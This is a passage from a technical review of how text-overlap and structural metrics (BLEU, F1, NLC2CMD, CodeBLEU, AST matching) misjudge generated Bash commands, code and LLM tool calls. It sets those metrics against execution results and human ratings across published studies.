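Both candidates get perfect scores on both F1 measures, and partial match scores the wrong one higher. The wrong candidate still has three matching calls because later calls refer to earlier results by label. For example, the text `sqrt(c)` matches even if `c` holds the wrong number. The opposite happened in the study by Noorain and colleagues, where the arguments were the numbers themselves, so one error made all the later calls fail to match.

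Basu and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave 18 of them one or three worked examples in the prompt and had them write the whole sequence at once. These are some of the results:

| Model | Examples in prompt | Function F1 | Full match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.74 | 28% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0.69 | 9% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 0.69 | 29% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.63 | 16% | 11% |
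| Hammer2.0-7b | 3 | 0.61 | 22% | 25% |
| xLAM-8x22b | 3 | 0.50 | 17% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3 | 0.41 | 7% | 14% |

Function F1 has some value, since the two models with the highest scores also have the highest win rates, but it is much less reliable for lower-scoring models. Llama-3.1-8B and Hammer2.0-7b have almost the same function F1, but Hammer gets the right answer more than twice as often. The largest Llama model has a far lower function F1 than the smallest but a slightly higher win rate. When DeepSeek-V3 got three examples instead of one, its win rate rose by 17 points but its function F1 didn't change.

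Full match, by contrast, rejects many call sequences that reach the right answer. With one example, DeepSeek-V3 matched the reference sequence on 9% of requests but got the right answer on 43%. So on at least 34% of requests, about four fifths of those it answered correctly, full match rejected calls that led to the right answer. Basu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that models may reach the same answer through different calls, as in the example with two divisions.

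In some rows of the table, the full-match rate is higher than the win rate. Llama-3.1-8B has a full-match rate of 16% and a win rate of 11%, and xLAM-8x22b has 17% and 6%. This should be impossible, because every reference sequence runs and gives the stored answer, so an exact copy ought to win. With three examples in the prompt, five of the 18 models show this pattern, although for three of them the difference is only one point.

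Basu and colleagues don't discuss these rows. One possible explanation is that the matching program is less strict than the program that runs the calls. If the matching program ignored a badly written label, for example, the sequence would match but then fail when the next call used that label. The researchers did find that models had trouble assigning and passing on these labels. But this explanation is a guess, and the fault could just as well be in the software that runs the calls. Until the cause is known, small differences between the two columns don't mean much.

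The best models got about 75% of requests right when only one call depended on another, but their win rates dropped sharply with two or more such dependencies.

The researchers also tried letting models see each result before choosing the next call. Mixtral-8x22B's win rate rose from 7% to 30%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 43% to 46%. Some of the stronger models occasionally worked out a result themselves instead of calling the function. They got the right answer despite faulty intermediate steps, so a win doesn't prove the calls were right.

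### Newer models on the same measures

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same five measures for three models newer than those in that table. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 has a function F1 of 0.80, a full-match rate of 42% and a win rate of 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within three points of it on all three measures. Scores have improved since GPT-4o, but the gaps between the measures remain. GPT-5.4 still fails almost a third of requests, and on at least 26% it gets the right answer with a sequence that doesn't count as a full match.

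The gap can be much wider for small models. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) measured a function F1 of 0.98 for Qwen3-8B but a win rate of 35%. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B had a function F1 of 0.93 and a win rate of 6%. Both F1 scores are higher than GPT-5.4's, but the two papers set up their tests differently, so only comparisons within each paper are safe.

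In one such comparison, Qwen3-8B scored higher than a fine-tuned model called Ouro-2.6B on all four measures that compare the calls with the reference, but Ouro had a slightly higher win rate, with 37% of answers right against 35%. The difference is small, but anyone who chose between these models by F1 or by sequence matching would have picked the one that got fewer answers right. The odd pattern from the original table also appears here. The untuned Llama-3.2-3B has a higher full-match rate (15.5%) than win rate (14.6%), which suggests that the cause may lie in the benchmark's scoring software.

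At the low end, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a function F1 of 0.39 for a model that matched no complete sequence of tool calls. Someone who saw only the F1 score might think the model could handle about two fifths of the requests.

### F1 in other recent benchmarks

Other researchers still report F1 for tool calls, usually alongside a stricter measure. Winata and colleagues tested 12 models in simulated customer-service conversations about flights, hotels and similar services. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 over tool names, at 93.3%, while Gemma 4 31B had 92.6%. But Gemma had an estimated 41% chance of passing a task in all three of three attempts, compared with 34% for Claude. Even the best model in the study failed to pass most tasks reliably, despite a tool F1 above 90%.

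The reversal between Claude and Gemma is weaker evidence against F1 than it looks, because the pass test has flaws too. To pass, a conversation must include every call and parameter in the reference and reproduce the reference's tool outputs exactly. Unlike F1, the test doesn't penalise extra calls, so an agent that books the right hotel and then a second one nobody asked for can still pass. F1 is the better measure on this point. The test also depends on the reference, as F1 does, so an agent that meets the user's request with different calls can fail.

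ToolLIFT adds an F1 score for the links between calls, where a link means that one call uses another's output. This score can detect when a model picks the right functions but connects them wrongly, which F1 over function names can't. It wouldn't help with the poster problem, because swapping the two arguments of a division doesn't change the links.

Stürmer and colleagues compared F1 with what generated code does when it runs. They had ten models write code that turns a description of a water network or another fluid system into calls to a simulator. These are function calls inside a program rather than an agent's tool calls, but they are scored the same way. The researchers ran the simulations and counted a component as correct if its average error was at most 5% of the range of the reference values.

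With the simulator's source code in the prompt, Qwen3-Coder-Next had a call F1 of 0.86 and an argument F1 of 0.77 on the water networks, but no component met the 5% limit. When the same model worked as a coding agent and could revise its code until it ran, the F1 scores rose to 0.90 and 0.81, but the share of correct components rose only to 6%. The remaining problems included wrong components and wrong unit conversions. Such a mistake may change only one name–value pair, such as a pipe's diameter in millimetres where the simulator uses metres, and still ruin the simulation.

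Some F1 scores in this study were also too low. Many models put their functions inside a class, against the prompt's instructions, and the scoring program didn't recognise those calls. It counted them as missing and gave no credit for their arguments, because it checks arguments only for calls it has found.

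## What experiments found when text scores were compared with behaviour

Worked examples show that BLEU and F1 can misjudge a command, but not how often they misjudge real ones. To measure that, researchers must also judge each output in a way that doesn't depend on how closely its wording matches the reference, either by having people read it or by running it.

### Seven Bash systems graded by people

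Lin and colleagues published both kinds of score for seven systems that translate English into Bash. Six were neural translation models, built by training each of two designs, Seq2Seq and CopyNet, in three ways: on characters, whole tokens or pieces of tokens. Unlike Seq2Seq, CopyNet can copy text such as file names from the request. The seventh, Tellina, chose a template for the command and then filled in the file names and other values.

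Three programmers judged each system's answers to 100 requests. The BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, cover the full development set of 549 requests.

| System | First answer correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| CopyNet, pieces of tokens | 31% | 55.3 |
| Tellina | 29% | 46.0 |
| CopyNet, characters | 25% | 49.1 |
| Seq2Seq, characters | 24% | 49.1 |
| CopyNet, whole tokens | 21% | 44.9 |
| Seq2Seq, pieces of tokens | 19% | 46.0 |
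| Seq2Seq, whole tokens | 10% | 36.1 |

BLEU scores and the programmers' judgments put the same systems first and last. The two rankings differed most on Tellina, which came second in the programmers' judgments but only tied for fourth on BLEU. Its BLEU score was the same as that of a Seq2Seq model that got 19% of the requests right.

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. For the two columns in this table it is about 0.78, which is fairly high. A developer who used BLEU to pick the best of the seven systems would have chosen correctly.

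The sample has only 100 graded requests, so a gap of a few points means little, and even the ten-point gap between Tellina and that Seq2Seq model could be partly luck. The programmers' judgements were consistent, however, with agreement between pairs of them on whole commands ranging from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

Lin and colleagues also tried an overlap score that counts only utilities, flags and Bash's reserved symbols, ignoring file names and other values. Three systems tied at 0.65 on this score, but the programmers judged the command structure correct in 41%, 47% and 53% of the systems' answers.

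### Twelve ways to decide whether two Bash commands are equivalent

Westenfelder and colleagues tested how well evaluation methods accept equivalent commands and reject non-equivalent ones. Their test set has two correct commands for each of 300 requests, so a good method should accept all 300 pairs. To make 300 non-equivalent pairs, they shifted the column of second commands by ten rows, which paired each first command with the answer to a different request.

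The experiment tested twelve methods on the 600 pairs, with a cut-off of 0.75 for every method that produces a similarity score. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that were equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the method accepted.

The NLC2CMD contest's metric compares utilities and flags. TF-IDF compares word counts and gives rare words more weight. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning, and a program can compare two texts by comparing their lists. The last three rows of the table use what the commands printed when Westenfelder and colleagues ran them. The counts in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded precision and recall.

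| Method | Precision | Recall | Equivalent pairs rejected | Non-equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.99 | 0.39 | 183 | 1 |
| Contest metric | 0.98 | 0.20 | 240 | 1 |
| TF-IDF on the commands | 0.99 | 0.46 | 162 | 1 |
| Embeddings of the commands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 36 | 50 |
| GPT-4, commands only | 1.00 | 0.51 | 147 | 0 |
| TF-IDF on the outputs | 0.99 | 0.65 | 105 | 2 |
| Embeddings of the outputs | 0.97 | 0.83 | 51 | 8 |
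| GPT-4, commands and outputs | 0.99 | 0.91 | 27 | 3 |

BLEU rejected about 183 of the 300 correct alternatives. Its overall accuracy was 69%, compared with the 50% that would come from rejecting every pair. Westenfelder and colleagues explain the low recall with cases such as `awk` and `sed`, which can do the same text processing but use different languages.

Running the commands helped even when the comparison method was crude. TF-IDF's recall rose from 0.46 to 0.65 when it compared the outputs instead of the commands. GPT-4's recall rose from 0.51 to 0.91 when it was given the outputs as well as the commands, so a large part of its difficulty had been predicting what a command would print.

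BLEU's recall on these pairs was 0.39, but the share of a model's correct commands that it would reject could be higher or lower than 61%. The people who wrote the second command in each pair were asked for an alternative, so they had a reason to make it different. A model may stay closer to the usual wording, which is often the reference's wording too, and then BLEU would reject fewer of its correct commands. If the model has its own habits, BLEU could reject more.

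### Why the high precision says little about near misses

BLEU's precision of 0.99 is weak evidence that it rarely accepts wrong commands, because the non-equivalent pairs in the test were mostly unrelated commands. A command that searches for files might be paired with one that prints the date, and the two would share almost no n-grams. A system trying to answer the request is much more likely to get one flag or value wrong.

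In the study's example, writing `-60` instead of `+60` in `find /workspace -type f -amin +60` lists the wrong files, but the BLEU score is 0.76, just above the cut-off. Longer commands with one wrong token usually score above the cut-off too.

If the test had used 300 near misses instead and BLEU had accepted half of them, it would still have accepted 39% of the equivalent pairs, but its precision would have been 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.50), or about 0.44. The one-half rate is hypothetical, but precision would fall sharply at any similar rate.

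In *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens (2026) reused the test to choose a cut-off for embeddings of command outputs, and were surprised that lower cut-offs did better. They found that the test's wrong commands were too easy to reject and didn't resemble the mistakes models make.

They then wrote a realistic wrong command for each task by hand, such as one that removes every file in a folder instead of only the text files. With these commands, the F1 score, which here combines the precision and recall of the accept-or-reject decisions, fell to 0.735 with the older scoring method and 0.798 with Jacobs and colleagues' improved method. Westenfelder and colleagues had reported 0.90 for embeddings of outputs on the easy pairs. The best cut-off for the embedding model that Westenfelder and colleagues had used rose to 0.92.

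Jacobs and colleagues didn't test BLEU on the harder commands, so their result is only indirect evidence about it. They compared what the commands did, and realistic mistakes still caused problems. BLEU would probably have done worse, because it compares only text, and a realistic mistake may change just one token.

### Programs that almost work

Studies of program code provide more evidence about near misses, because models that write code produce a lot of code that is almost right.

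Tran and colleagues sampled 375 methods from the output of each of three systems that translate Java to C#. The methods came from nine open-source projects whose developers had already converted them by hand, and the developers' versions served as references. One programmer with more than eight years' experience scored each translation from 0 to 4. A 4 meant that the code did the same thing as the reference, a 3 that it needed small changes and was worth fixing, and a 0 that it was useless.

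The rank correlations between BLEU and the programmer's scores were 0.52, 0.57 and 0.66, an average of 0.58. BLEU therefore had some value, but individual BLEU scores were unreliable. Among one system's outputs with a BLEU score of 0.75, the programmer's scores ranged from 1 to the maximum of 4. One fully correct method had a BLEU score of only 0.4, partly because it used a different kind of loop from the reference and partly because a missing space had merged two tokens.

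The programmer made 2,250 such judgements in about 45 hours, or about 72 seconds each, and nobody else checked them. The scale also mixes correctness with willingness to repair the code, so it doesn't quite measure whether the code works.

Running the code gives a cleaner standard. Chen and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter version of their Codex model to generate many solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises with tests. In plots for four randomly chosen problems, the BLEU scores of the solutions that passed overlapped considerably with those of the solutions that failed. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, found the same for two problems in Verilog, a chip-design language, using a simulator to check the results. Both papers show plots for only a few problems and don't measure the overlap.

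*ICE-Score* (2023) reports the rank correlation between BLEU and passing the tests for HumanEval solutions in four programming languages. The correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, with an average of 0.27.

The weakest relation between text scores and behaviour was in *Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Meta's LLM Compiler as a decompiler, a program that turns machine-level code back into a higher-level language. They used a generator to write 1,024 random C programs that each print a checksum, a number calculated from the program's intermediate results. They compiled each program, had LLM Compiler translate the machine-level code back, then compiled and ran the translation. A translation passed if it printed the original checksum. They calculated BLEU by comparing the original machine-level code with the code compiled from the translation.

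When the researchers compiled the programs without optimisation, 338 translations passed, and 228 others compiled but didn't pass. The mean BLEU score was 0.77 in both groups, and the correlation between BLEU and passing was −0.03. Scores from a version of BLEU that counts only single tokens were slightly higher for the failures, and their correlation with passing was −0.13.

With heavy optimisation, the mean BLEU score was 0.60 for translations that passed and 0.57 for those that failed, and the correlation between BLEU and passing was 0.18. Näumann and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.35, but the highest was for CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for program code.

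These results leave out every translation that didn't compile (458 of the 1,024 without optimisation). The test programs were also randomly generated C, which is unlike anything a person would write. The paper's breakdown of the failures doesn't add up to its totals, though this probably doesn't affect the comparison of means. The study is strong evidence that BLEU can't distinguish working programs from broken ones once both compile, at least for this kind of code. It is weaker evidence about Bash, where many wrong commands fail immediately with an error.

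### Comparing whole systems

Researchers often use BLEU only to decide which of two systems is better. That doesn't require an accurate score for every output, because errors in individual scores could cancel out over a large test set.

Tran and colleagues built a counterexample by rearranging the blocks of code in one translation system's output in ways that leave BLEU unchanged. The programmer's average rating fell from 0.88 for the original output to 0.62 for the scrambled version, a drop of about one step on the five-step scale from 0 to 1. No real system scrambles its output like this, so the experiment shows that outputs with equal BLEU scores can differ in quality, but not how common this is.

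Evtikhiev and colleagues' study of real systems gives a better idea. It uses CoNaLa, a collection of programming questions with Python answers. Most of the answers are one line long, so they are closer to Bash commands than whole programs are. Sixteen programmers rated how helpful the answers were, and each answer received about 4.5 ratings on average. The table shows their combined ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. TranX is a neural code generator, and reranking means choosing the best of several candidate answers.

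| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| TranX with extra training data | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| TranX with extra data and reranking | 33.1 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 59.9 |

BLEU puts the first four systems in the right order. But it gives Codex about the same score as the best TranX system, although the programmers rated Codex about 20 points higher. The TranX systems had trained on more than 2,000 CoNaLa examples, while Codex was given only three in its prompt. TranX's BLEU scores were probably raised because it had learnt how CoNaLa's answers are usually worded and Codex hadn't.

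Five systems give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more systems by replacing 1% to 30% of a system's answers with better or worse ones. This gave them 81 systems, including the originals. They compared every pair and checked whether the BLEU scores matched the programmers' judgement of which system was better, if either was.

For pairs whose BLEU scores differed significantly by 5 to 10 points, BLEU and the programmers' ratings disagreed 12% of the time. Above 10 points, the rate was 0.6%. Among pairs with no significant difference in BLEU, the programmers' ratings differed significantly in 85.5%. The researchers recommend not trusting a difference of less than five points on CoNaLa with any of the metrics they tested. For BLEU, a threshold of ten points looks safer.

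The artificial systems share most of their answers, so these percentages don't come from thousands of independent tests. On a second dataset, of code for cards in a computer game, BLEU scores and human judgments differed on 45% of the pairs. But those systems all came from two originals, which people couldn't reliably tell apart either.

None of these programmers ran the code. They also gave credit for answers that were wrong but useful. That makes sense for a person who wants help with a line of Python, but it is less relevant for an agent that runs the line immediately.

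### Why the correlations differ

The studies produced correlations from slightly below zero to almost 0.8:

| Study | What was compared | Standard of correctness | Correlation with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | seven Bash systems | votes of three programmers | 0.78 |
| Tran and colleagues | single C# methods | one programmer's score, 0 to 4 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| *ICE-Score* | single solutions to exercises | tests | 0.17 to 0.40 |
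| Näumann and colleagues | single decompiled programs | checksum | −0.13 to 0.18 |

Part of the difference comes from the standard of correctness. A person may give half-right code a 2 out of 4, much as BLEU gives partial credit, but the same code gets no credit from tests and checksums. The programmer in Tran and colleagues' study could also see the reference, and may have given higher scores to code that resembled it.

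Pass-or-fail results also limit how high an ordinary correlation can go. If the scores follow a bell curve and the higher-scoring half of the outputs all pass while the lower-scoring half all fail, the correlation is only 0.80, even though the score separates them perfectly. The values Näumann and colleagues got are too far below 0.80 for this limit to explain them, but it makes the numbers in the table harder to compare.

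The mix of outputs probably matters more. Suppose a test set has 100 correct commands and 100 near misses, and half of each group has a BLEU score of 0.6 and half has 0.8. The correlation between BLEU and correctness is zero. Adding 100 irrelevant commands that all score 0.1 raises the correlation to 0.48, although BLEU still can't separate correct commands from near misses.

Näumann and colleagues dropped everything that didn't compile, which removed many of the worst outputs and kept the hard cases. Westenfelder and colleagues included unrelated commands, which are easy to reject, so BLEU had few false accepts. Better models write less gibberish, so their wrong outputs are more likely to be near misses. A correlation measured on the weak systems of 2018 could therefore overstate how well a text score predicts whether a current model's output works.

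Combining different problems can also raise the correlation between BLEU and correctness. Easy problems tend to have short, standard solutions, which pass more often and match the reference more closely. BLEU and correctness would then rise together across problems even if BLEU couldn't separate working solutions from failing ones within any single problem. The plots for HumanEval and VerilogEval avoid this because each covers only one problem.

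Averaging scores over whole systems hides errors in individual scores if the errors affect every system about equally. Lin and colleagues' neural models were all trained on the same Bash corpus, so they tended to write commands in similar ways, and BLEU ranked them fairly well. It did worse with Tellina, which worked differently, and with Codex. The same explanation may apply to *ConsistencyChecker* (2025), which calls BLEU "surprisingly useful" for programming tasks after finding a high correlation. That paper uses BLEU to calculate a consistency score from many pairs of outputs, not to accept or reject a single program.

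### Cloud configurations and tool calls

Papers on configuration files, which control cloud services and automated build systems, often report both text scores and behaviour. *CloudEval-YAML* (2024) scores each file with BLEU, edit distance and exact match, then tests it on a virtual cluster of servers. *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in CI/CD Configuration Translation* (2025) reports both how many translated build files run successfully and their scores on a BLEU variant that reduces the effect of very common n-grams.

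*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) does something similar for Terraform, a language for setting up cloud services, and treats the benchmark's verification as the best sign that a configuration will work. Because the paper reports both kinds of score, readers can check whether they rank the systems in the same order. Finding out how often BLEU misjudges individual files would require comparing the two results for each file.

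*Doc2CI* (2026) uses eight similarity measures for build configurations and adds validity checks, because a file can resemble the reference without being valid. One check compares the file with the build service's official format specification. This catches a misplaced field, but a valid file can still deploy the wrong version of a program.

Some researchers still use text overlap to score commands. *LLPut* (2025) tests how well models extract commands from bug reports. It notes that a command must match exactly to run correctly, which is a reason to use exact match, but it relies mainly on BLEU with 1-grams and 2-grams and describes scores above 0.50 as a sign of high quality. That version of BLEU gives 0.82 to the `find` command that deletes everything because `-delete` comes too early.

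For tool calls, NESTFUL is still the clearest comparison of scores with behaviour. Its models had almost the same F1 over function names but very different rates of correct answers. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software package for evaluating models and agents, gives an example of three runs that have the same F1 over calls but differ in which calls the agent makes at the same time and which it makes in sequence. If one call needs the result of another, an agent that makes both at once sends the dependent call before its input exists. *AuditKIT* scores this separately, but warns that this score also measures agreement with the reference, not success at the task.

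An overlap score can also let wrong calls through when it serves as a backup to exact matching. *UniToolCall* first looks for an exact match after standardising the values, but also accepts a call as a "semantic match" if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7. In the bank-transfer example, the call that sends 5,000 euros instead of 500 shares six of seven tokens in order and scores 0.86, while the one that swaps the accounts shares five of seven and scores 0.71. Both would pass if this rule were applied to the whole call.

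A test of a scoring method should include wrong calls like these. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studies models that judge tool calls, but its data would also suit a test of F1 or ROUGE-L. The data includes 2,334 correct calls for financial queries and a wrong version of each, made by a rule that changes a single argument. Such a rule can't reproduce every mistake a model makes, so the study also uses 630 requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one from a real model.

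## Comparing parsed structure instead of text

BLEU and token F1 treat a command as a series of tokens, without regard to what each token is for. A scoring program can recover each token's role by *parsing* the command, which means using the language's grammar to work out the command's parts and how they fit together. In a *structural match*, the program compares the parsed candidate and reference part by part, without running either.

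### Parsing and syntax trees

A parser usually produces a *syntax tree*, in which each part of the command hangs from the part it belongs to. Here is a simple one for the reference command that deletes old files:

```
find
  .
  -type
    f
  -mtime
    +7
  -delete
```

Unlike a list of tokens, the tree records that `+7` is the value of `-mtime`. An *abstract syntax tree*, or AST, also leaves out spacing, quotation marks and other punctuation that only helps the parser find the parts.

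These two tool calls make the same bank transfer:

```
transfer(source="checking", destination="savings", amount=500)
transfer( amount = 500, destination = 'savings', source = 'checking' )
```

If a program splits the two calls at spaces, they have no token in common, so BLEU and token F1 are both zero. After parsing, both calls consist of the function `transfer` and the same three labelled values.

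Whether a structural match can safely ignore the order of arguments depends on the language. The values in a tool call are labeled, so their order doesn't matter. In `cp data backup`, only the order shows which folder is the original. With `find`, swapping two conditions is usually harmless, but moving `-delete` before the conditions deletes everything under the search path. A structural match for Bash therefore needs separate rules for different utilities.

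Parsing also catches malformed commands. To clean the data for the NLC2CMD contest, Agarwal and colleagues parsed every command, rebuilt its text from the tree and kept it only if the rebuilt text was identical to the original. This check removed commands with broken syntax, unknown utilities or flags the utility doesn't have, but it couldn't catch well-formed commands that did the wrong thing.

### The NLC2CMD metric

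The contest's metric pairs the candidate's utilities with the reference's, in order. A pair with different utilities contributes −1. If the utilities are the same, the program calculates a flag score:

*S* = (2 × shared flags − all distinct flags) / larger flag count

"All distinct flags" is the number of flags that appear in either command, counting each flag once. The pair then contributes (1 + *S*)/2, which is 1 if the flags are the same. The program adds up the contributions, divides by the number of utilities in the longer command, and multiplies by the confidence the system gave its answer (1 by default).

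In one of the organisers' examples, the reference is `find / -name linux` and the candidate adds five unnecessary flags. The commands share one flag out of six, so *S* is (2 − 6)/6 and the score is 1/6. The metric ignores arguments.

Applying the formula to the five commands for deleting old files gives these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | NLC2CMD metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-7` instead of `+7` | no | 0.64 | 1 |
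| `-delete` moved to the front | no | 0.51 | 1 |
| no age condition | no | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| `-exec rm -f {} +` instead of `-delete` | yes | 0.46 | 0.5 or −0.25 |
| the two conditions swapped | yes | 0 | 1 |

The metric fixes BLEU's worst false reject, since swapping the conditions no longer lowers the score. But it ignores the order of flags, so it also gives full marks to the command that deletes everything. The near miss with `-7` gets full marks too, because only an argument has changed.

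The correct `-exec` version and the reference use four distinct flags between them and share two, so *S* is 0 and the score is 0.5. If the parser counts the nested `rm` as a second utility, that utility has no match in the reference, and the score falls to (0.5 − 1)/2, or −0.25.

A correct command that uses a different utility scores even lower. If the only reference is `ls -R /dirpath/`, then `tree /dirpath/` scores −1. In the organisers' example of a wrong utility, `touch directory`, which creates an empty file instead of a folder, gets the same score against `mkdir directory`.

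A similar case arose when the contest's winning system was asked to find all empty files under the current directory and delete them. The reference used `find` to list the files and `xargs` to pass them to `/bin/rm`. The system returned `find Path -type f -empty -delete`, which works once the user replaces `Path` with a dot. The formula gives this answer −0.25, or −0.5 if `rm` counts as a third utility. The contest used the best score among up to five answers, so the system may still have scored well on this request.

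Agarwal and colleagues had practical reasons for leaving arguments out. People often look up the right utility and flags and then fill in their own file names, so a command with placeholders can still be useful. Some requests don't contain all the values the command needs. Predicting full commands is also harder, and the organisers wanted a simpler task for the contest's first year. They couldn't easily run the candidate commands instead, because the test set was still growing during the contest and commands without arguments are incomplete.

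This reasoning works well for file names but less well for a value like `+7`, which determines which files the command deletes. The organisers later acknowledged that ignoring arguments also hides details like `-type f`, so the user may have more to fix than a few placeholders.

A system could raise its score without improving its commands. One team gained 0.043 points, about a twelfth of the winning score of 0.532, mainly by lowering its system's confidence on requests it was likely to get wrong. Until the organisers changed the formula, a system could also avoid a negative score by adding a final answer with zero confidence.

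### RUBY and CodeBLEU

Tran and colleagues designed a metric called RUBY to replace BLEU in their work on translating Java into C#. RUBY can compare two programs as lists of tokens, as syntax trees or as *program dependence graphs*, which link each statement to the statements that supply its values or decide whether it runs. Two programs can have the same dependence graph even if they use different kinds of loops.

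For each representation, the similarity score depends on how many edits would turn one version into the other. For trees, the formula is:

tree similarity = 1 − edits / (nodes in reference + nodes in candidate)

RUBY uses the graph score if it can build graphs for both programs, the tree score if it can only build trees, and the token score if the code doesn't parse.

The table shows how closely each score followed the programmer's judgements for the three translation systems. The last column is the number of translations, out of 375, for which Tran and colleagues could calculate a graph score.

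| System | BLEU | Tokens | Trees | Graphs | RUBY | Translations with a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mppSMT | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 239 |
| lpSMT | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 75 |
| GNMT | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 128 |

The graph correlations are impressive, but they leave out most of the broken code, so they aren't directly comparable with BLEU's. RUBY scores every translation, which makes its correlations comparable, and they were higher than BLEU's on all three systems.

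The tree formula can still score a near miss above a correct command. The reference `find` command has seven nodes, and changing `+7` to `-7` takes one edit, so the wrong command scores 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. The correct `-exec` version has eleven nodes and takes five edits, so it scores 1 − 5/18, or 0.72. The formula also scores bad matches too high. Relabelling all seven nodes takes seven edits, so a command that shares only its shape with the reference still scores 0.5.

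Shuo Ren and colleagues introduced CodeBLEU in 2020. It is a weighted sum of four scores, each with a weight of 1/4 by default:

- ordinary BLEU
- a version of BLEU that gives more weight to the language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`
- the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's syntax tree
- the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate, where a link records where a variable gets its value

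The tree comparison ignores names and values, and the data-flow comparison replaces variable names with standard ones. A correct program can therefore use different variable names without lowering either score.

However, a wrong value can also leave the tree and data-flow scores unchanged. Suppose a short program of ten different tokens sends 5,000 euros instead of 500, with the wrong number near the middle. Its BLEU score is 0.66. The keyword-weighted score is at least as high, because the wrong token isn't a keyword, and the tree and data-flow scores are both 1. CodeBLEU is therefore at least (0.66 + 0.66 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.83, so adding information about structure has raised the score of a program with a serious error. In a weighted sum, full marks on the other parts can offset a mistake that ruins the result.

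### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

A structural match can avoid this problem by requiring every part to be right. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that checks tool calls this way because running every tool would be impractical with thousands of functions.

*APIGen* (2024) describes the matcher's checks on names, required parameters and types, and *ChatGLM* (2024) mentions that it also compares calls with a list of possible answers. Together, the steps are:

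1. Parse the output into a function name and labelled values.
2. Check that the function name is the one in the reference.
3. Check that all required parameters are present and that there are no unexpected ones.
4. Check that each value has the right type, such as a whole number for `amount`.
5. Check that each value is on the list of accepted values for that parameter.

A call must pass every step to count as correct. When a request needs several independent calls, the matcher pairs the generated calls with the reference calls regardless of order.

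The earlier examples give these results:

| Candidate | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| transfer with the accounts swapped | no | fails |
| transfer of 5,000 euros instead of 500 | no | fails |
| `permanent=false` added to `delete_file` | yes | passes only if the answer list allows it |
| `permanent=true` added to `delete_file` | no | fails |
| restaurant booking for `5 December 2026` | depends on the tool | passes only if the list includes this format |

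Both wrong transfers fail at the last step, although pair F1 gave them 0.33 and 0.67. Whether the default-value and date examples pass depends on how thorough the annotators were. *UniACE* (2026) restates the Berkeley rules for a model judge and fails any call with a parameter that the reference doesn't mention. An annotator can keep this rule from rejecting the correct call with `permanent` by listing the parameter as optional and accepting false as its value. For the date, the annotator also has to know which formats the booking tool accepts.

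Comparing argument values is essential. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses "AST matching" to score five other sets of tool-call tasks, including API-Bank, and describes it as a check of function names, parameter presence and types. A matcher that checked only those would accept a transfer with the two accounts swapped, since both account names are strings. Readers of an AST score therefore need to know whether the matcher compared values.

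Checking a call in steps also shows where it went wrong. *RGFC* (2026) uses this to tell the model, for example, that the function name doesn't exist, a required parameter is missing or a parameter name looks misspelled. This feedback is based only on the tool descriptions and the model's own call, so it doesn't reveal the reference answer. For the same reason, checks on names and parameters can't detect that a call sends money in the opposite direction from what the user wanted.

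### How often the Berkeley matcher is wrong

In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) had to score tool calls without running them, because the calls used thousands of tools, many of them private. They tried Berkeley's matcher on five datasets, studied the calls it rejected and wrote a replacement. The table shows the share of GPT-5.3-chat's answers that each matcher accepted.

| Dataset | Requests | Berkeley matcher | Switchcraft matcher |
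|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, single-turn | 2,351 | 84% | 87% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 60% | 86% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44% | 88% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17% | 82% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0% | 53% |

The Switchcraft team found five recurring faults in the Berkeley matcher. It rejected lists with items in a different order, even when the order didn't matter. It failed calls that left out a default value if the reference spelled that value out. It could also fail calls over differences in capitals, punctuation or timestamp format. It couldn't handle values with other labelled values nested inside them. It also confused a list of alternative answers with a single answer that was itself a list.

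The two matchers rarely disagreed on Berkeley's own tasks. The replacement accepted 67 calls that the original rejected, and rejected 6 that the original accepted. This close agreement makes sense because the annotators wrote the answer lists for the original matcher. References from other datasets usually contain one plain answer, and the original matcher can give a good model a very low score on them.

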